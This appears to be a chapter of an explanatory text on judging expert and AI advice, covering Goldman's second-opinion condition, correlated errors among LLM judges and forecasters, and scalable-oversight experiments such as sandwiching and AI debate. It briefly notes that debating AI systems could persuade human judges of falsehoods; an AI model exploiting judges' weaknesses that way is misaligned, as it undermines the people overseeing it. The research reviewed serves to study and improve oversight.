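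In these cases, a fairly short piece of evidence settles the question. The evidence is less conclusive for programs than for proofs, because a program can pass every test and still be faulty, as often happened in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. For a forecast about 2060, no such evidence exists yet, so checking is much better at exposing careless forecasts than at confirming sound ones. A false citation or an arithmetic error can show that the argument for the forecast is bad, but no single fact available today can show that the forecast is good.

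Even when a question has a definite answer, checking an answer can take more work than producing one, because an AI system can write a plausible answer in minutes. *UQ* (2025) gave language models questions that nobody had solved and used an automated validator to screen the answers. Answers to 144 questions passed. People managed to check 91 of these and confirmed correct answers to only ten, six of them in mathematics. The researchers didn't have the expertise to check every answer, so they published them for others to examine. Newer models may be better at both answering and screening, but the experiment shows how easily unchecked answers can accumulate.

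### When a second opinion counts

If the evaluator can't check a judgement herself, she can ask a second expert. According to Goldman, the second opinion adds evidence if, and only if, the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when he is wrong. The followers in Goldman's guru example don't meet this condition, so their agreement adds nothing to the guru's opinion.

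Suppose a council wants to know whether an old dam would survive a major storm, and starts by thinking the chances are even. It asks an engineer who is right about such questions 80% of the time, whichever the true answer is. He says the dam would survive. He would say so 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so the odds move from 1 to 1 to

0.8 / 0.2 = 4 to 1,

which is a probability of 80%.

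A second engineer then agrees with him. To account for her agreement, the council divides the chance she would agree if he were right by the chance she would agree if he were wrong, then multiplies the odds that he is right by the result.

| Second engineer | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | New odds | Probability that the dam would survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
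| Conditionally independent, right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 4 × 4 = 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Follower | 100% | 100% | 4 × 1 = 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Partly independent | 90% | 70% | 4 × 1.29 ≈ 5.1 to 1 | 84% |

Two sources are *conditionally independent* if, once we know the truth, learning one source's opinion doesn't help us predict the other's. The two engineers in the first row will often agree, but only because both tend to be right.

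Goldman points out that a second expert who sometimes disagrees with the first may still have no independent view and add no evidence. He calls her a *non-discriminating reflector* if she is just as likely to agree with the first expert when he is wrong as when he is right. If she agrees 40% of the time in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 40/40, or 1, so her agreement doesn't change the odds that he is right.

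The partly independent engineer's disagreement would be more informative than her agreement. She disagrees with the first engineer 10% of the time when he is right and 30% of the time when he is wrong, so her disagreement would lower the probability that he is right from 80% to 57%. An evaluator who asks several similar advisers should therefore take most notice when one disagrees with the rest.

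The calculation also shows why a smaller group of experts can outweigh a larger one. If two independent engineers say the dam would survive, while one equally good engineer and twenty of his followers say it wouldn't, the odds are 16 to 4 that the two are right.

A layperson can't measure these percentages but can ask how the second expert reached her opinion. Goldman describes two good ways to reach one. The second expert may work independently of the first, for example by running her own experiment, or she may listen to his reasons, look for objections he hadn't considered, and agree only if she finds that they fail. A council can arrange the first kind of check by commissioning a new survey of the dam from an engineer who hasn't seen the earlier report. Such a check is harder to arrange for a forecast of share prices in 2060, since economists all rely on much the same history.

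### AI systems that check one another

A person with a chatbot's forecast can get a second opinion from another company's chatbot within a minute. Developers do this on a large scale, asking several language models to judge which of two answers is better and often treating agreement among these *AI judges* as a sign that the verdict is right. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may assume experts are conditionally independent unless we have evidence to the contrary, and there is now a good deal of such evidence for AI systems.

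*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably match more than a third of the time. But matches were more common between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

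Kim and colleagues found that when AI models judged other models' answers, they overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge rejects a correct answer it believes is wrong.

A majority vote among models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A user who consulted all 15 would nearly always have seen the right answer, but would not have known which one it was.

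A simple formula shows how much a panel is worth. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. It is the same correction that applies to a forecaster's record on related questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

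Newer models make fewer errors, but they share more of them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, the three together were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company.

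We can put these figures into Goldman's terms. If two judges are each right 92% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second agrees with the first about 96% of the time when the first is right and about 60% of the time when the first is wrong. When the two agree, they are right about 95% of the time, which is barely better than the 92% for one judge. Two equally accurate but independent judges would be right 99% of the time when they agreed.

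A much weaker judge can be almost as useful for this purpose if it makes different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues also tested small open models that were right only about 66% of the time, but whose errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the leading models. If one of these small models agrees with a leading model, the chance that they are right is about 94%. A panel also needs accurate members, however. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones brought the majority's accuracy to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok achieved on their own.

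*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that agreement among separately trained models can be a good way to pick out correct answers to reasoning problems, but that how well this works also depends on how different the models' errors are.

Most of this work tests judgements about questions with known answers. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Even unrelated forecasts can produce a correlation this high, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome. Any two forecasters will tend to be too high together when an event doesn't happen and too low together when it does. For example, if half the events happen and two people pick unrelated numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors will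 have a correlation of about 0.86. Better evidence of a shared mistake is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested whether averaging AI models' forecasts helps. Fifteen models without internet access forecast 94 questions that resolved after all their training data ended. The average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Averaging people's forecasts had clearly helped in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but these models were often confident in the same wrong direction.

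Douven then used 160 earlier questions to set a weight for each model. The weighted forecast scored 0.241, a little better than always saying 50%. The formula tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', regardless of accuracy. It gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, so its forecast fell when theirs rose. The models' answers therefore contained some useful information, but Douven needed resolved questions to extract it.

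### Non-experts working with an AI

Checking by other AI systems leaves open whether a person can supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment to study it, known as *sandwiching* because the AI's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the AI without consulting anyone who knows the subject. Experts then grade the answers, so researchers can see which methods would have worked without experts.

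*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) was the first well-known trial, but it is now mainly of historical interest because the AI was far weaker than today's. The researchers gave participants 100 multiple-choice exam questions, or 100 questions about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed, and let them chat with the AI as they liked. The study used existing answer keys in place of experts.

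| | Exam questions | Questions about long stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90% | 94% |

People and the AI together did better than either alone. Participants found they could catch some errors by asking for specific facts before asking for an answer, restarting the conversation to see whether the AI would give the same answer, and demanding quotations they could find in the story.

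However, each figure for people comes from only four participants. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who hardly counted as a non-expert because they had scored 84% or 89% without help. The researchers also showed participants the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn when to trust the AI. Someone judging a forecast for 2060 gets no such feedback. Participants were also overconfident. When the four people's combined answer to an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

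*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses the data and suggests a simpler explanation for the success on exam questions. Participants who exchanged more than one message with the AI were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the AI told them. Because people and the AI knew different things, this would raise the combined score even if nobody was good at spotting the AI's mistakes. The link between longer conversations and wrong answers doesn't prove this, since people may have had longer conversations about harder questions. But if this explanation is right, the benefit will shrink as AI systems come to know nearly everything their users know.

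Sandwiching also needs someone who can grade the result. Experts can grade an answer about contract law, but they could grade only the reasoning behind Yingling's plan, as Choukhmane and colleagues did for similar advice.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues tested how well people do when they lack the knowledge to answer questions themselves but have plenty of time to check. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered surgery, two areas of law and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and specialists had verified which was correct.

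Participants first gave their own probability for each answer. They read a detailed answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time" (it was right on 75% of the questions). They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without a chatbot and gave a final probability. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

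The list didn't help. People who received it were right 73% of the time and those who didn't were right 74% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Specialists thought only about 40% of the suggested points would have led a non-expert in a useful direction. Both groups did about as well as someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 and skipped the roughly 16 hours of research.

After their research, participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second round, in which they could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A long answer may contain many true claims even if its conclusion is false, and participants may have become more confident each time they confirmed one.

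Goldman's condition applies to this kind of check as well as to second opinions. Suppose the facts check out in 95% of sound forecasts and 90% of unsound ones. An evaluator who is 50% confident that a forecast is sound should become only about 51% confident after confirming its facts. Correct records and arithmetic are a reason not to reject the hydrologist's forecast, but they give little reason to believe that she has judged the dam and the storms correctly.

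Another ten people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they were also right 73% of the time. The two best, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people who had seen the answers, while the two worst scored 50% and 58%. This is only a hint that seeing the answer first held some people back, because the group was small and wasn't part of the random assignment. But it agrees with an earlier finding by Bansal and colleagues, cited by Bowman and colleagues, that people work less well with an AI if it gives its answer before they have tried the problem. An evaluator who wants a second opinion, either her own or another expert's, should get it before anyone reveals the first one.

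### Debate between AI systems

If a person tends to side with the only adviser she hears, hearing a second may help. In *debate*, a method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Developers train each system to win, which rewards it for pointing out the other's errors. The judge then only has to recognise a weak step in an argument when an opponent points it out, rather than find it herself. The method works only if it is generally easier to persuade her of the truth than of a falsehood, which is far from certain because AI systems are skilled at persuasion.

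The main experiments with human judges, by Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024, compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears a single adviser. In both studies, judges were more accurate after a debate. Khan and colleagues also found that with more capable advisers, judges in consultancy agreed with the adviser more often and were right less often. But the researchers assigned each adviser a side to argue, and half the time it was the wrong one. A judge who always believed her adviser would therefore have scored 50%, which made consultancy easy to beat.

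In ordinary life, advisers choose which answer to give, and good advisers are usually right. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested this situation by having weaker AI models judge a stronger model that chose its own answer. Debate had no consistent advantage overall. It helped the judges when the stronger model had chosen the wrong answer but hurt them when it had chosen the right one.

Recchia and colleagues found something similar in an earlier experiment with human judges. They asked 192 people four questions each, on medicine, law and Lojban. When the researchers asked an AI the same questions directly, it answered three of each person's four correctly. All participants could question the AI in a chat, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers.

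| | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| People before the chat | 55% |
| People after the chat, without the opposing arguments | 69% |
| People after the chat, with the opposing arguments | 73% |
| AI alone | 75% |

The difference between 69% and 73% could be due to chance. But when the AI's answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more likely to get the question right. Their stated probabilities were somewhat less accurate overall, because the other group sided more firmly with an AI that was usually right. Reading both arguments thus made people less inclined to defer to the AI, which helps most when the adviser is often wrong.

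People overcame the AI's wrong answer in 72 conversations. In 20 of these, the AI switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, the participant caught it in a contradiction or pieced together the answer from what it said. Recchia and colleagues warn that this won't work on a more capable system whose mistakes are consistent with one another. As of 2025, they knew of no published test in which any oversight method helped human judges do better than they did by listening to a leading AI model that chose its own side.

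If both debaters are copies of the same model, they will share its blind spots, and both may fail to raise the point that would have decided the question.

A debate between two AI systems might give Yingling useful facts about her retirement plan but still leave her with the judgement she needed help with. Suppose one system argues for 80% in stocks, citing a century of American returns, and the other replies that many other countries' markets did worse over the same period. Yingling can look up both claims, and she has learned something that a single adviser might have left out. But if the first system then says that the American economy is still unusually strong, and the second says that share prices already reflect its past strength, she has to decide how much each point matters.

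Experiments on debate and oversight mostly use questions with known answers, so that researchers can tell whether the judges were right. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people argued about forecasts whose outcomes were not yet known, so nobody can yet say whether those who changed their minds about the distant risks became more accurate.

Researchers could test debate on forecasting questions that resolve within a few months. Judges would give a probability before and after each debate, and the researchers would compare the two Brier scores once the outcomes were known. As in the forecasting contests, though, an improvement might come largely from recent news, which would help much less with a forecast about 2060.
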